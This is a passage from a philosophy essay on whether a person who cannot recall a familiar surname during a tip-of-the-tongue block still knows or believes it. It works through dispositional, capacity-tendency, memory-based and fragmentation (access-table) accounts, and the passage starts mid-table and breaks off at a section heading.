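| To conclude that the woman shares her name with an Adriatic port | Cognitive | Missing |

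Most of the dispositions she retains operate only when someone else supplies a name. Hearing "Ancona" will end the block, but she is disposed to recognise the name before she hears it. She can no longer use the name, in speech or in thought, unless someone supplies it.

Schwitzgebel describes a very similar pattern in himself: he would recognise the last names of many college acquaintances and answer correctly if someone asked whether a suggested name was right, but he could not produce the names in answer to an open question. He offers this as a mixed set of dispositions so common that no one finds it strange. By this standard, the Ancona speaker is an in-between case. It would be misleading to say that she believes the surname is Ancona if she is about to introduce the woman to a guest, but reasonable to say so if she has to pick out the woman's badge from a tray.

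On this theory, her disposition to reject "Arezzo" counts towards her profile whatever her reason for rejecting it. It counts only slightly, because it also fits believing that the surname is Ascoli.

Ambardekar describes a student, Saraswati, who works out from scattered clues that Elizabeth I died in 1603. She suspends judgment about one of the steps, and writes the date only because she has to write something. Ambardekar concludes that, on Schwitzgebel's theory, Saraswati knows the date but neither fully believes it nor wholly lacks the belief. This verdict is weaker than the claim that she does not believe it, but Ambardekar argues that it is enough to refute the thesis that knowledge entails belief. It is doubtful, however, that Saraswati knows the date when she has not accepted a premise on which it depends.

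The general argument also has a gap, because even if belief can be in-between, knowledge might become unclear at the same point. As Schwitzgebel's memory of the telephone number fades, it becomes harder to say that he believes it was his number, but also harder to say that he knows it. A defender of the entailment thesis could accept this and still hold that whoever *clearly* knows something clearly believes it. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel therefore need cases in which knowledge is clear but belief is not. They think Kate's is one, and they appeal to what their survey respondents said about her.

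### Moore and Botterill's objection

Moore and Botterill argue that dispositional profiles group unlike cases together. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, a person tries to remember the name of an old university friend, Konstantin. After twenty years, the person can recall it only with effort or from a list. After another twenty, it may take a vivid reminder of some incident. Moore and Botterill regard this as a failure of access, because successful prompting shows that the name is still stored. They contrast it with the case of Antonio, who feels sure in church that there is a higher power but does not defend the idea in debates. They think Antonio has conflicting beliefs. Schwitzgebel's theory treats both people as partly matching a stereotype, and so does not capture this difference.

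Their second objection is that most beliefs have no stereotype to match. How a person acts on a belief depends on everything else in her mind. Socrates believed that the cup contained hemlock, and he drank it. Someone who believes that it is 6.30 a.m. may leap out of bed or go back to sleep. The beer example seems to work because so many people want beer. But the belief that Napoleon died on St Helena has hardly any typical effects except a readiness to say so when asked, and even that requires a wish to be informative. Moore and Botterill conclude that a belief is a piece of information, which different people use in different ways.

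If they are right, believing that an acquaintance has a certain surname might involve only a readiness to give the name when asked, since few desires depend on it. The Ancona speaker lacks that readiness, so the theory would have the awkward implication that she has no such belief at all.

Schwitzgebel can answer part of this. He agrees that what believers do depends on what they want, and that nobody can define belief in terms of behaviour alone. He is not attempting such a definition, so he can mention desires when he describes the dispositions. What a person wants also affects their feelings less than their actions. Socrates would surely have been surprised to feel well an hour later, and a reader who believes that Napoleon died on St Helena would be surprised by a plaque in Paris marking the room where he died. As the table shows, surnames have a fuller profile than Moore and Botterill's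 argument suggests, because people recognise them and object when others get them wrong.

Schwitzgebel has a harder time explaining why all the missing dispositions return together. When the speaker exclaims "Ancona!", she becomes able, all at once, to write the name, say it silently and draw conclusions from it. A single stored item becoming accessible would explain this more easily than a list of dispositions does. He allows that theories of stored representations will sometimes work better than his own, which he means to supplement them.

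Their objection gives less support than one might expect to the view that the speaker believes. They warn against treating a stored representation as settling what a person really believes, which they accept may be vague. So they think there is a definite fact about whether the name is in her memory, but that having it there is not enough to make her a believer.

### Whether the capacity outlasts the tendency

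The capacity-tendency account has a more serious difficulty with the Ancona speaker. If she keeps her capacity to give the surname during the block, it is not obvious why she would lose her tendency to give it.

People commonly keep capacities that they cannot exercise at the moment. A swimmer with cramp can still swim, in the sense that she has not lost the skill. In the same sense, the Ancona speaker can give the surname, because she gave it yesterday and will give it again shortly. But tendencies outlast single failures at least as easily. Someone who tends to arrive on time still has that tendency on the one morning when she is late. The speaker therefore has both the capacity and the tendency to give the surname when asked if we consider any reasonable period, and neither if only the present moment counts.

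The juggler example does not remove this difficulty, because she usually fails, while the speaker only occasionally blocks on a familiar name. The comparison would suit a man who blocks on his neighbour's name nine times out of ten. He has the capacity to recall it but not the tendency, so the account implies that he knows the name without clearly believing that it is hers.

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel say that Kate's lack of the tendency "may be fairly short-lived", so they evidently think that a tendency can lapse for a minute. They would then have to explain why the capacity does not lapse for that minute too. Otherwise they are judging knowledge over the long term and belief over the short term, which is close to the mistake Cohen thought people were making about the examinee.

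Schwitzgebel's distinction between excused and unexcused failures to show a disposition might supply the explanation. An excused failure does not count against the belief at all. Joe may believe that there is beer in his fridge and still not offer any because he is stingy, because speaking would set off a bomb, or because he has blacked out. But if he sincerely denies having beer, and neither outside circumstances nor a misunderstanding explains the denial, the failure is unexcused. Failures caused by distraction or faulty reasoning fall in between.

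It is unclear whether a memory block counts as an excused failure. It is inside the speaker, unlike the bomb, and the rest of her mind is working, unlike Joe's during a blackout. Schwitzgebel considers the idea that a failure is excused when it occurs only in a narrow range of circumstances and the rest of the pattern returns once they pass. A block that affects one name for a few moments seems to qualify. If it is excused, however, the speaker fully believes that the surname is Ancona, and the theory supports the rival view that she both knows and believes. Schwitzgebel does not think any firm rule separates excused failures from unexcused ones. The decision depends partly on how widely the pattern breaks down and partly on how much the breakdown matters to whoever is describing her. His account therefore allows the block to be treated as unexcused, but gives no strong reason to treat it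 that way.

A more promising reply, which does not depend on how long the failure lasts, is that a capacity may need only one dependable route to success, whereas belief needs consistency across many. Even during the block, the speaker can pick out the right surname if someone reads out a list, and she can correct a mistake. She therefore has a capacity she could exercise now, but lacks half of the profile for belief. This fits Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel's concession that nobody can have the capacity needed for knowledge without at least a little of the tendency. It explains why she would be an in-between case rather than someone who simply lacks the belief.

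The reply makes knowledge rather easy to have. It implies that someone who could pick "Konstantin" out of a list forty years after university, but could not otherwise recall it, still knows his friend's name. Some people will accept that, but a teacher who asks for a name on a written test will not give credit for a blank page because the pupil could have recognised the answer. If knowing the surname requires being able to produce it, the Ancona speaker's capacity is blocked along with her tendency, so she has no better claim to know the name than to believe it.

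## The view that the person does not know until recall returns

One could argue that the Ancona speaker does not know the surname until she recalls it, because she cannot use it during the block. On this view she lacks both the knowledge and the belief, so the entailment thesis survives.

The person may even seem to agree that she does not know, since "I've forgotten her name" sounds like an admission of ignorance. Frise (2023), in *Epistemological Problems of Memory*, grants that it might seem common sense that people no longer know what they forget. But the same speaker also says "I know it", so her words support both sides.

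### What the speaker cannot do

The weakest reason for saying that she doesn't know the surname is that she can't state it. Moon's *Knowledge and Belief* discusses the knowledge norm of assertion, according to which a person is warranted in asserting something only if she knows it. The norm explains why a listener can challenge an assertion by saying "You don't know that". But it doesn't imply that a person can state everything she knows. For example, someone who has lost her voice still knows her friends' names.

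Her inability to reason from the surname matters more. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* reports Moon's claim that anyone who remembers a fact can use it as a premise to justify some conclusion. If the same is true of knowledge, and the speaker cannot use the surname as a premise, she does not know it.

Moon was arguing that remembering requires believing, not that blocked speakers are ignorant. The argument counts against a blocked speaker's knowing the surname only if "can use it as a premise" means that she could do so now, with the cues she has. In another sense she can use it even while blocked, as a swimmer with cramp can swim.

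### Forgetting something one knows

Whether someone who says "I've forgotten" is admitting ignorance depends on what forgetting is. In the chapter *Forgetting* (2018), Frise rejects the idea that people forget whatever they are not recalling, since at any moment they are not recalling most of what they remember well. He also denies that forgotten information must have disappeared or become irretrievable. If someone who has studied a list of astrophysics terms fails to recall it today, despite good hints, her feeling that she is forgetting it is accurate even if she could have recalled it on another day.

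On Frise's own theory, a person is forgetting something at a given time if and only if:

1. she has learned it by then;
2. she fails to bring it to mind from her own memory; and
3. either she intends to bring it to mind by then, under some description, or it is inaccessible to her.

The Ancona speaker meets all three conditions. She learned the surname, she fails to bring it to mind, and she is trying to recall it under the description "that woman's surname". Someone who knows her locker combination well but isn't trying to recall it doesn't meet the third condition, so she hasn't forgotten it. Frise uses "inaccessible" to mean more than a single failed attempt, so he can say that the surname remains accessible during the block, although it is inaccessible in Tulving and Pearlstone's sense.

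None of the three conditions requires ignorance. Frise describes a trivia player who cannot recall that James Monroe was the fifth American president, and holds that the player is forgetting the answer while still knowing it. Someone who thinks the Ancona speaker is ignorant could accept the conditions and reject Frise's verdict, but would need an argument that does not rest on the word "forgotten" alone.

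### Lehrer on the unconfident examinee

Keith Lehrer replied to Radford in 1968 by denying that the examinee knows the date. As Moon reports, Lehrer argued that Jean does not know that Elizabeth died in 1603 because he does not know that his answer is correct. With the linking premise written out, the argument is:

1. Jean has answered "1603", and he knows that this is what he answered.
2. He does not know that his answer is correct.
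3. If he knew that Elizabeth died in 1603, he would know that his answer is correct.
4. Therefore, he does not know that Elizabeth died in 1603.

Jean seems not to know that his answer is correct, because he thinks he is guessing. The linking premise also seems true, because the step from knowing the date to knowing that "1603" is right is so small. However, Moon cites an objection by Murray, Sytsma and Livengood (2013) that Radford would reject this inference, because he finds it intuitive that Jean knows the date.

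Radford could say that Jean knows the date but doesn't know that he knows it, and so doesn't know that his answer is right. Or he could say that Jean does know that his answer is right but doesn't realise it. Either way, the argument will persuade only someone who already doubts that Jean knows.

Lehrer's later theory gives a fuller reason for the same verdict. Mattey (2002), in *Lecture Notes, Lehrer's Theory of Knowledge, Chapter 2, Truth and Acceptance*, explains that Lehrer came to prefer the term "acceptance" to "belief". To accept a claim in the sense that matters for knowledge, a person must evaluate it with the aim of accepting all and only what is true. She is then ready to affirm it in appropriate circumstances and to use it to justify other conclusions. The examinee does not accept the date. Lehrer concedes that the examinee once knew it, but says the "knowledge has vanished".

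Lehrer agrees with Radford that the case is borderline, and he defends his choice by considering what people need knowledge for. Science and practical decisions depend on claims that people are prepared to criticise and defend, and the examinee is not prepared to defend his date.

Radford's supporters can object that the examinee gets the date right because he remembers it. Lehrer answers with the example of a man who insists that Elizabeth died in 1306. This man's answer also comes from memory, but nobody would explain it by saying that he knows the date. Lehrer concludes that memory can explain the examinee's answer even if he does not know the date. Mattey replies that the two men differ in competence, because only the examinee's memory is working properly, and people often credit someone with knowledge for doing something competently.

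Lehrer's standard counts less clearly against the Ancona speaker than against the examinee. She cannot use the surname as a premise during the block, but she accepted it when she learned it and has never changed her mind, whereas the examinee refuses to endorse his own answer. If acceptance is a readiness to affirm the surname in appropriate circumstances, she may accept it throughout the block. Anyone who denies that she knows the surname therefore needs a reason other than lack of confidence.

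Lehrer also suggests a way for "I know it" to be true even if the Ancona speaker does not know that the surname is Ancona. He grants that the examinee knows *the correct answer*, which people say even of a lucky guesser in a quiz, but denies that the examinee knows *that Elizabeth died in 1603*. Similarly, one might say that the Ancona speaker knows what the surname is but not that it is Ancona. Mattey objects that if "know" means the same in both statements about the examinee, there seems to be no reason to accept one and deny the other. The suggestion is even less natural for the Ancona speaker, who hasn't given the correct answer even by luck.

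### Frise's case against stored beliefs

Representationalism seemed to give the best support for saying that she believes throughout, since her belief could survive the block as a representation in her "belief box". Frise argues, more radically, that if representationalism is true, the box contains only beliefs that are currently active in thought or action. He remains neutral on whether representationalism is true.

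His evidence comes from psychologists, who have mostly abandoned the idea of memory as a storehouse. They have found that information usually changes when it enters memory, when it settles there and when a person retrieves it. People tend to keep the gist of what they learn and fit it to what they already know. They often remember a picture as extending beyond its edges.

The situation in which people recall something also affects what they recall. A leading question can add details to a memory. People who have studied a list of words on one theme often recall the theme word, although it was not on the list. Kelley and Lindsay found in 1993 that people who had recently heard the name "Hickock" were more likely to give it as Buffalo Bill's surname instead of Cody.

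Frise infers that memory mostly stores fragments from which a person can generate a thought, not a representation of the thought itself. Being able to generate a thought is not enough for believing it, since people can also use what is in memory to generate thoughts they have never had before.

He adds that even a representation that survived intact would not be in the belief box. Someone who has only imagined beer in the fridge may store a representation that there is beer in the fridge. When it later comes to mind, she endorses it only after unconscious processes determine whether it came from experience or imagination and produce enough confidence in the result. On this account, recall creates a new belief rather than reactivating an old one, so the Ancona speaker does not believe during the block that the surname is Ancona. If knowledge requires belief, she does not know it either.

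The evidence that content changes is less convincing for surnames than for most other memories. Frise allows that some representations, such as those of well-memorised facts, may persist unchanged. A familiar surname is a good candidate, because the speaker eventually recalls exactly "Ancona" rather than the gist of a name. Frise answers that it would be odder for people to have stored beliefs only about such facts than to have none at all. But oddness is a weak reason to deny that people have stored beliefs about these facts, which may include the surname.

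His point about endorsement applies to surnames too. A representationalist could reply that a representation is in the belief box if the person would normally endorse it when it came to mind. Frise objects to standards of this kind because, in the right circumstances, people take something they imagined for something that happened, so a loose standard would imply that they believe everything they have ever imagined. The word "normally" may avoid this result, since people do not usually make that mistake.

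### A substitute for stored knowledge

If there are no stored beliefs, the sleeper does not believe that 7 + 5 = 12, and so, given the entailment thesis, she doesn't know it. To soften this result, Frise introduces a derivative sense of "believe", marked with a D. A person D-believes a claim if and only if she is disposed to believe it, she is disposed to believe that she believed it before, and she is not disposed to think that her most recent attitude to it was anything other than belief. She D-knows the claim if and only if it is true, she D-believes it, and she is disposed to know it.

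The sleeper D-knows the sum. The Ancona speaker also seems to D-know the surname, because when it comes back she will believe it, and the belief will not feel new to her. So anyone who uses D-knowledge to explain why the sleeper seems to know arithmetic should also accept that "I know it" is true in one sense during the block.

Frise calls his definitions first approximations, and the man who never learned the surname is a problem for them. If a reliable friend told him that it was Ancona, he would believe this, know it, and think that he had believed it before. So he seems to D-know the surname before his friend says anything. The definitions could avoid this by excluding dispositions that depend on new information. The Ancona speaker would still meet them, because she needs no new information to recall the name.

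### Justification and what a person can access

Another argument that the speaker does not know the surname relies on the premise, which most philosophers accept, that knowledge requires justification. On one version of internalism, which Frise mentions without endorsing, what a person is justified in believing depends only on what is specially accessible to her. During the block, the speaker has access to a strong feeling that she knows the surname, to other facts about the woman, and perhaps to the surname's first letter. None of this favours "Ancona" over "Ascoli". If nothing else counts, she has no justification for believing that the surname is Ancona, so she does not know it.

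Internalism does not always require this access. In a broader sense, it is only the view that people with the same mental lives have the same justification, and a surname in memory may be part of the speaker's mental life whether or not she can retrieve it. Some philosophers also hold what Frise calls a time-slice theory, on which only how things are now directly matters for what a person is justified in believing now. But how things are now can include what she has in memory, so the block removes her justification only if justification also requires access.

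A strict access requirement would leave most other beliefs unjustified too, because at any moment people are conscious of evidence for very few of their beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to relax the requirement. Feldman and Conee suggest that a belief in memory can have a "stored justification", meaning evidence the person could recall. Others, including Audi and Carl Ginet, hold that a disposition to recollect something can justify believing it even when the person is not recollecting it.

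On both proposals, the sleeper keeps her justification. Moon goes further and argues that people know many things while asleep without then having any evidence on which their beliefs are based, so knowledge does not require such evidence. A supporter of Audi and Ginet could reply that a sleeper's disposition to recollect is itself evidence.

Whether the Ancona speaker stays justified during the block depends on whether she still has the disposition to recollect the surname, or could still recall her evidence. Someone who thinks she still knows the surname will say that the block only masks the disposition. Frise complains that it is not clear enough when a person has a disposition to recollect, and a blocked name illustrates the difficulty.

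Preservationists avoid this question by holding that a justified belief stays justified for as long as memory keeps it, unless the person acquires a reason to doubt it. Frise argues that failed recall is a problem for them. Suppose someone considers whether something she believes is true, and nothing comes to mind. If this failure lowers her justification, preservationists have trouble explaining why. If it does not, her belief is better justified than that of someone who recalls it dimly, since dim recall presumably does lower justification.

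A preservationist could reply that dim recall gives a person some reason to doubt the answer that comes to mind. The Ancona speaker has no such reason, because no answer has come to mind, and she is still sure that the right one is in her memory. This reply still assumes that she has a belief to preserve, and she has none if Frise's argument about stored beliefs is correct.

### Losing knowledge and getting it back

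When the surname comes back, the speaker will probably say "I knew it all along". Someone who denies that she did has to explain how she knows it now without having relearned it. The most direct answer is that her knowledge lapsed when the block began and returned when it ended.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a precedent for knowledge returning in this way. A person knows that Plato taught Aristotle until her friends, as a prank, give her convincing reasons to think that Plato never existed. She still believes that Plato taught Aristotle but no longer knows it, because she now has good reason to doubt it.

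Suppose she later forgets the prank. Frise reports that Jennifer Lackey and Sven Bernecker have argued that memory can restore a belief's justification in such cases, because the person still has her original justification and has lost the misleading reason for doubt. If so, she knows again that Plato taught Aristotle, although she has no new evidence for it.

The prank case provides an answer to the objection that nobody can come to know a surname just by waiting. The speaker learned the surname Ancona long ago, and waiting only removes an obstacle. But the prank gave its victim a reason to doubt that Plato taught Aristotle, whereas the memory block gives the speaker no reason to doubt that the surname is Ancona. The prank case therefore makes it credible that knowledge can return without new learning, but does not show that a memory block takes knowledge away.

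One could also explain "I knew it all along" as an illusion. Frise compares the impression that beliefs persist in memory to the impression that a refrigerator light stays on when the door is shut, which arises because the light is on whenever anyone looks. He also cites research in which people's current beliefs often biased their sense of what they used to believe. The speaker has just recalled "Ancona", and may be mistakenly assuming that she also knew it during the block.

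This explanation fits the block badly. The speaker searched her memory during the block and did not find the name. She also said "I know it" before the name came back, when she had no active belief about the surname to bias her.

A more general difficulty is that everyone takes some time to recall a name, even a familiar one. Until it comes, they cannot assert it or reason from it. If this meant that they did not know the name, people would briefly not know the answer to almost every question they go on to answer correctly. A defender of the view could relax the standard, as one can for belief, and require only that the answer come within a reasonable time. The sleeper meets this requirement if the time includes waking her. The Ancona speaker fails it if the limit is a few seconds but may meet it if the limit is a few minutes.

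The defender could say, as Lehrer does about the examinee, that the case is borderline and philosophers have to choose. But then the claim that the speaker does not know the surname is a proposal about how to use the word "know", and one can reject it while accepting that she cannot recall the name.

The requirement also has to specify what someone asks her, because she can confirm the surname but cannot supply it.

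## The view that access depends on the question asked

The Ancona speaker cannot say what the surname is when asked, but if someone asks whether it is Ancona, she says yes at once. The three positions so far try to give a single answer to whether she knows the surname. On a fourth view, that question has no answer until someone specifies what she must be able to do with the surname.

Elga and Rayo illustrate the idea with phone books. In the early 1980s, computer hackers prized reverse phone books, which list entries by number instead of by name. A hacker who wanted to trick information out of the person at a certain number would look up their name and use it to gain their confidence. An ordinary phone book for the same area contains the same listings, but he would have had to search hundreds of pages to find the name. Jack's memory of his neighbour is like an ordinary phone book, because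 he can recall her apartment from her name but not her name from her apartment. The same one-way pattern also occurs in language models.

### The word that ends in "mt"

When asked for an English word that ends in "mt", many people cannot think of one, but they agree immediately when someone suggests "dreamt".

Elga and Rayo raise a second puzzle, which is why the solver found the question hard when she already knew the word "dreamt" and how to spell it. If a friend had told her that "dreamt" ends in "mt", she might have thought, "I knew that already." They answer that she had the information all along, but it was not accessible, by which they mean immediately available, for the purpose of answering that question. When she thinks of "dreamt", information she already had becomes accessible for a new purpose.

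One could object that the solver does learn something, because it may never have occurred to her that "dreamt" has this unusual ending. In Audi's terms, she may have had only a disposition to believe it. Elga and Rayo mention a similar objection and say they doubt it, but give no argument. The objection is weaker in the case of the Ancona speaker, who has certainly thought before that the woman's surname is Ancona.

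The two cases also differ in how much the person cannot do. The solver can easily use "dreamt" in a sentence, and fails only when she has to search for words by their last two letters, which people rarely do. The Ancona speaker cannot do the main things people use surnames for.

The general idea comes from David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, who suggested in the 1980s that one person can have several separate bodies of belief. In an example that Elga and Rayo adapt from Lewis, Andy treats Charing Cross Road as running east to west when he walks to Leicester Square, but north to south when he goes by train. Each picture of London is coherent and guides some of his journeys. Philosophers call a mind like Andy's fragmented. The Ancona speaker's beliefs don't conflict, but she has more information available for some purposes than for others.

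### A table for the Ancona speaker

Elga and Rayo represent such a mind with an access table. Each row pairs a situation, such as having to answer a certain question, with the information the person can immediately use in it. We can predict what she will do from the table and her desires, because she will try to get what she wants using the information in the row for her current situation. Jack's row for hearing a name and having to give the apartment contains the information that the person in 23-H is named Beatrice Ogden, but his row for the reverse task contains nothing relevant.

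The second column below does the same for the Ancona speaker during the block, in the variant where she remembers the first letter. The other columns show what each of the three earlier positions implies about each row.

| Task | Information she can use | She knows and believes | She knows without clearly believing | She does not know until recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the surname | Nothing that singles out Ancona | The block masks her belief | She lacks part of what belief requires | She does not know it |
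| Give the first letter | It begins with A | Her belief partly shows | She uses part of her capacity | She knows the letter but not the surname |
| Choose from "Treves, Ascoli, Ancona" | It is Ancona | Her belief shows | She uses her capacity | The list restores her knowledge |
| Reject "Arezzo" | It is not Arezzo | Her belief probably shows | She probably uses her capacity | She knows one name that it is not |
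| Greet the woman by name | Nothing that singles out Ancona | The block masks her belief | She lacks part of what belief requires | She does not know it |

The first two positions give the same verdict in every row but explain the failures differently. The third changes its verdict only when the list brings the name back. Someone who thinks that knowledge is relative to a task needs nothing beyond the second column. On this view, the person trying to recall the surname has it for choosing from a list but lacks it for greeting the woman, and there is no further fact about whether that person *really* has it.

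The table also makes sense of her search. She cannot produce the name directly, but she can recognise it, so she runs through "Asti, Ascoli, Arezzo?" in the hope of listing it. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, treat choosing what to think about as a choice like any other, rational if it is the person's best way to get what she wants given the information she can currently use. Their example is Dr Watson, who has to decide whether to bet on a complicated logical sentence. He works through it a piece at a time, and what he learns at each step becomes available to him in every row of his table.

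In the same model, the surname would enter every row at once when the speaker exclaims "Ancona!", which fits the sudden change that Schwitzgebel's theory had trouble explaining. But Elga and Rayo offer the model as a simplified account of logical reasoning in someone with a perfect memory, so it needs changes to cover people who forget names. It also doesn't explain what causes the sudden change.

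Another difficulty is how finely to divide the tasks. The rows for giving the surname and greeting the woman contain the same information, so one row for producing the name might do for both. But if seeing the woman's face would bring the name back, the two tasks need separate rows. Elga and Rayo want enough rows to capture as many of the person's rational dispositions as possible, but few enough to keep the description reasonably systematic. With too many rows, the table becomes a list of everything the person would do in every situation and explains nothing.

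### How much help is compatible with having known

The view needs to distinguish situations that draw on what a person has in memory from situations that give her the answer. Suppose we add a row to the table for the situation in which someone has just told the speaker that the surname is Ancona. The speaker could then use the surname, but so could a stranger who had never heard of the woman. If having the information for at least one task were enough for knowing it, everyone would already know whatever they could be told.

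The philosophers C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher faced this problem about memory in "Remembering" (1966). As Michaelian and Robins explain in *Beyond the Causal Theory?* (2018), they held that someone remembers a past event if and only if:

1. she represents the event now;
2. she experienced it when it happened; and
3. her experience caused her present representation through a memory trace.

Requiring a trace excludes cases of relearning. For example, Roger goes to a magic show and tells his friend Lane about it. An accident then wipes out all of Roger's memories, and Lane tells him stories about his past, including the show. Roger can now describe the show again, and his experience of it helped cause his description, since Lane knew about the show only from him. But Roger has relearned what happened, not remembered it, because the information came back to him through Lane and not through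 a trace of his own.

Martin and Deutscher wanted to allow for prompting, since people often remember something only when somebody reminds them. In their view, someone who needs a great deal of prompting can still be remembering rather than relearning, as long as a trace of the original experience also contributes to the recall.

Their theory concerns events, but the distinction applies just as well to surnames. A friend might tell the Ancona speaker that the surname is also the name of an Adriatic port, then that it begins with "An", and finally ask, "Is it Ancona?" The last question contains the whole name, but if she answers "Yes!" because of what she has in memory, she is still remembering. A stranger would not know whether the answer was yes, though he could have worked out "Ancona" from the first two hints if he knew some Italian geography. So a hint that contains more letters of the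 name does not necessarily give more away.

If the friend announces that the surname is Ancona, both the speaker and the stranger will end up believing it. The friend could tell them apart by announcing a wrong name just as confidently. The stranger would accept "Arezzo", but the speaker would probably object.

This test is not conclusive, because a person can have a trace that plays no part in producing the answer. In another of Michaelian and Robins's examples, Roger is hypnotized at the magic show, which leaves him highly suggestible whenever someone hypnotizes him again. If Lane tells him about the show while he is in that state, Roger will agree with whatever he hears. He may have a trace of the show, but his suggestibility produces his answer. Martin and Deutscher therefore required the trace to provide the content of what the person recalls, and to contain at least as much information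 as she recalls.

That requirement distinguishes a cue that helps someone recall a surname from one that supplies it. Suppose the speaker remembers only that the surname begins with A and is the name of a city. When her friend suggests "Ancona", it fits what she remembers, but "Ascoli" would have fitted equally well, so she has learned the rest of the name from her friend. If what she remembers is instead enough to rule out every other surname, her friend has only helped her recall the name, as the category names helped Tulving and Pearlstone's students. So she may have known the name even if she had to hear all of it, provided that her own memory establishes that it is right.

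Philosophers have found it hard to say exactly what kind of causal connection this involves. Sven Bernecker requires an uninterrupted chain of traces from the time of learning to the time of remembering. In *Contiguity and the causal theory of memory*, Robins (2020) argues that this requirement is too weak to exclude relearning and too strong to allow prompting. Other critics, whom Langland-Hassan discusses in *Propping up the Causal Theory*, object that several past experiences can shape a single trace, which makes it harder to say which event a person is remembering. This objection matters less for a surname, because the speaker has probably heard "Ancona" many times and is not being asked which occasion she remembers.

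Neither the speaker nor her friend can be sure whether a causal condition of this kind is met. When she says "Yes, Ancona!", she may not be able to tell whether her memory or her friend's confident tone persuaded her. Martin and Deutscher knew that their account goes beyond what people can observe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes their remark about the "partly theoretical nature" of the everyday notion of remembering.

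### What the table leaves open

Elga and Rayo argue that every adequate description of Jack has to relate his information to tasks somehow. They consider the reply that Jack has no belief about the name of the person in 23-H until a question brings it to mind. If so, something about him before the question must explain why he answers it so easily. The obvious candidate is a memory that becomes a belief only when he recalls it. But then a description of his mind has to specify which questions would make him recall it, which is the same information an access table contains.

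This argument applies to all three earlier positions. Someone who says that the block masks the speaker's belief has to say which questions would elicit the belief despite the block. Someone who says that she regains her knowledge on recall has to say what would make her recall the name. The other positions therefore need the table too, and accepting it does not commit anyone to the fourth. Only the fourth position includes the further claim that once the table is complete, there is nothing more to say about whether she knows.

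The table does improve on calling someone an in-between case. Elga and Rayo describe a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups, but who helps a police artist draw a fat man without a beard. A second witness does the reverse. Describing both as confused about whether the culprit had a beard does not distinguish them, but their access tables do. Kate and the Ancona speaker are a similar pair. Both may be in-between believers, but they fail at nearly opposite tasks.

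But the table does not explain why the speaker can do one task and not the other. Describing the surname as inaccessible to her for the purpose of saying it does not explain her silence. The hacker's difficulty is easier to understand because everyone knows that phone books are in alphabetical order. Elga and Rayo reply that a table can explain behaviour by revealing patterns in it, and they deliberately leave open what mechanism produces the patterns. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from an approach that explains limited access to information by how a mind processes its representations. The same table would fit either approach, though on the second the speaker's beliefs might not be divided at all, and she might merely have trouble finding one of them.

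Elga and Rayo are also neutral about whether the person has stored the information. They borrow an analogy from Rohit Parikh, who notes that some book buyers only want their books quickly and do not care whether the seller keeps copies in a warehouse or prints them to order. Similarly, a theorist who wants to predict what someone will do may not care whether she has stored a fact or can quickly reconstruct it. This neutrality protects access tables from Frise's argument against stored beliefs. But anyone who uses a table to decide what a person *knows* cannot be so neutral, because they must find out where the information came from to distinguish the speaker from a stranger who has just heard the name.

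### The plain "I know it"

The speaker says of the surname "I know it", without adding that she knows it for the purpose of recognising it. Defenders of the fourth view have to explain this remark, since it is part of what made the case puzzling. Schwarz's *Logical omniscience* makes a similar point about research on people who fail to know every logical truth. "Credence", meaning degree of belief, is a theoretical term, and the data are remarks like "I don't know the 12th digit of pi" and mistakes such as miscounting one's change. "Access" is also a theoretical term, and here the data are that the speaker says "I know it" and does not give the name.

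Perhaps "know" tacitly refers to the task under discussion. Someone could then say both "I've forgotten her name" and "I know it" without contradiction.

However, she says "I know it" when someone has just asked her for the surname. The task under discussion is the one she is failing at, so if the suggestion were right, her remark should sound plainly false. A defender could say that the listener charitably takes her to mean some other task. But the listener could interpret "I believe it" just as charitably, and that remark would still baffle him. The suggestion therefore does not explain the difference between the two verbs.

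One could instead add a row to the table for the question "Do you know her surname?" Calabi notes that a person in this state answers yes. The new row would contain information about the person herself, namely that she knows the surname. It would predict her remark but not show that it is true, since the man who never learned the surname would give the same answer.

In 1996, Lewis tentatively proposed a rule that would make the remark true, on which a person knows something if any one of her mind's compartments knows it. If each row of the table counts as a compartment, the speaker knows the surname because she can pick it out of a list. Elga and Rayo reject the corresponding rule for belief. In their 2021 paper, they show the problem with a similar rule for confidence, using the example of a woman struggling to complete a crossword entry that ends in "MT". In the row for when someone has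 mentioned "dreamt", she is highly confident that it is an English word with that spelling. In the row for working on the crossword unaided, she has low confidence in this, and so high confidence that it is false. If one row were enough for her to be confident of something, she would be confident both that "dreamt" is a word with that spelling and that it is not.

Requiring every row to agree does not work either, because it would imply that she is not confident that "dreamt" is a word with that spelling. She obviously is confident of this and just cannot bring it to mind.

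The objection to the one-row rule does not apply to knowledge, because nobody can know something false. The woman may be confident in some row that "dreamt" is not a word, but there is no row in which she knows this. So Lewis's rule for knowledge could be correct even if the matching rules for belief and confidence are not. Knowing would then require success in only one kind of task, while believing would require a broader pattern. This is the capacity-tendency account in a different form. It explains in the same way why "I know it" sounds better than "I believe it", and it too makes knowledge too easy to have. It also needs Martin and Deutscher's distinction to exclude rows in which someone supplies the answer.

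Elga and Rayo hold that knowledge, belief and confidence all depend on the table as a whole, and they do not adopt Lewis's rule. As a rough guide, they say it is appropriate to attribute a set of beliefs and desires to someone if and only if it predicts dispositions similar enough to those her access table predicts. The woman with the crossword passes this test easily, because she can write, read and spell "dreamt", and one difficult clue hardly matters.

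The guide is less helpful about the Ancona speaker, who during the block has only some of the dispositions that go with believing that the surname is Ancona. It is also a better guide to belief than to knowledge, because a man who is confident of the surname because of a lucky guess does not know it but may have all the same dispositions as someone who learned it.

Even for belief, the guide depends on how much similarity is enough. Elga and Rayo take their standard from Schwitzgebel, who counts the dispositions "that ordinary people would regard as characteristic" of a belief. So how many of these dispositions the Ancona speaker needs depends partly on ordinary people's judgments.

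## What ordinary speakers say

Rose and Schaffer point out that most of the philosophers who disagreed about the unconfident examinee in the 1960s thought the answer depended on when English speakers would say that someone knows something. They disagreed about what English speakers would say, but nobody ran a survey to find out. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel ran one decades later, and other philosophers then ran more. None of these surveys concerns a person in a tip-of-the-tongue state, so they bear on the Ancona speaker only indirectly.

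### Five stories

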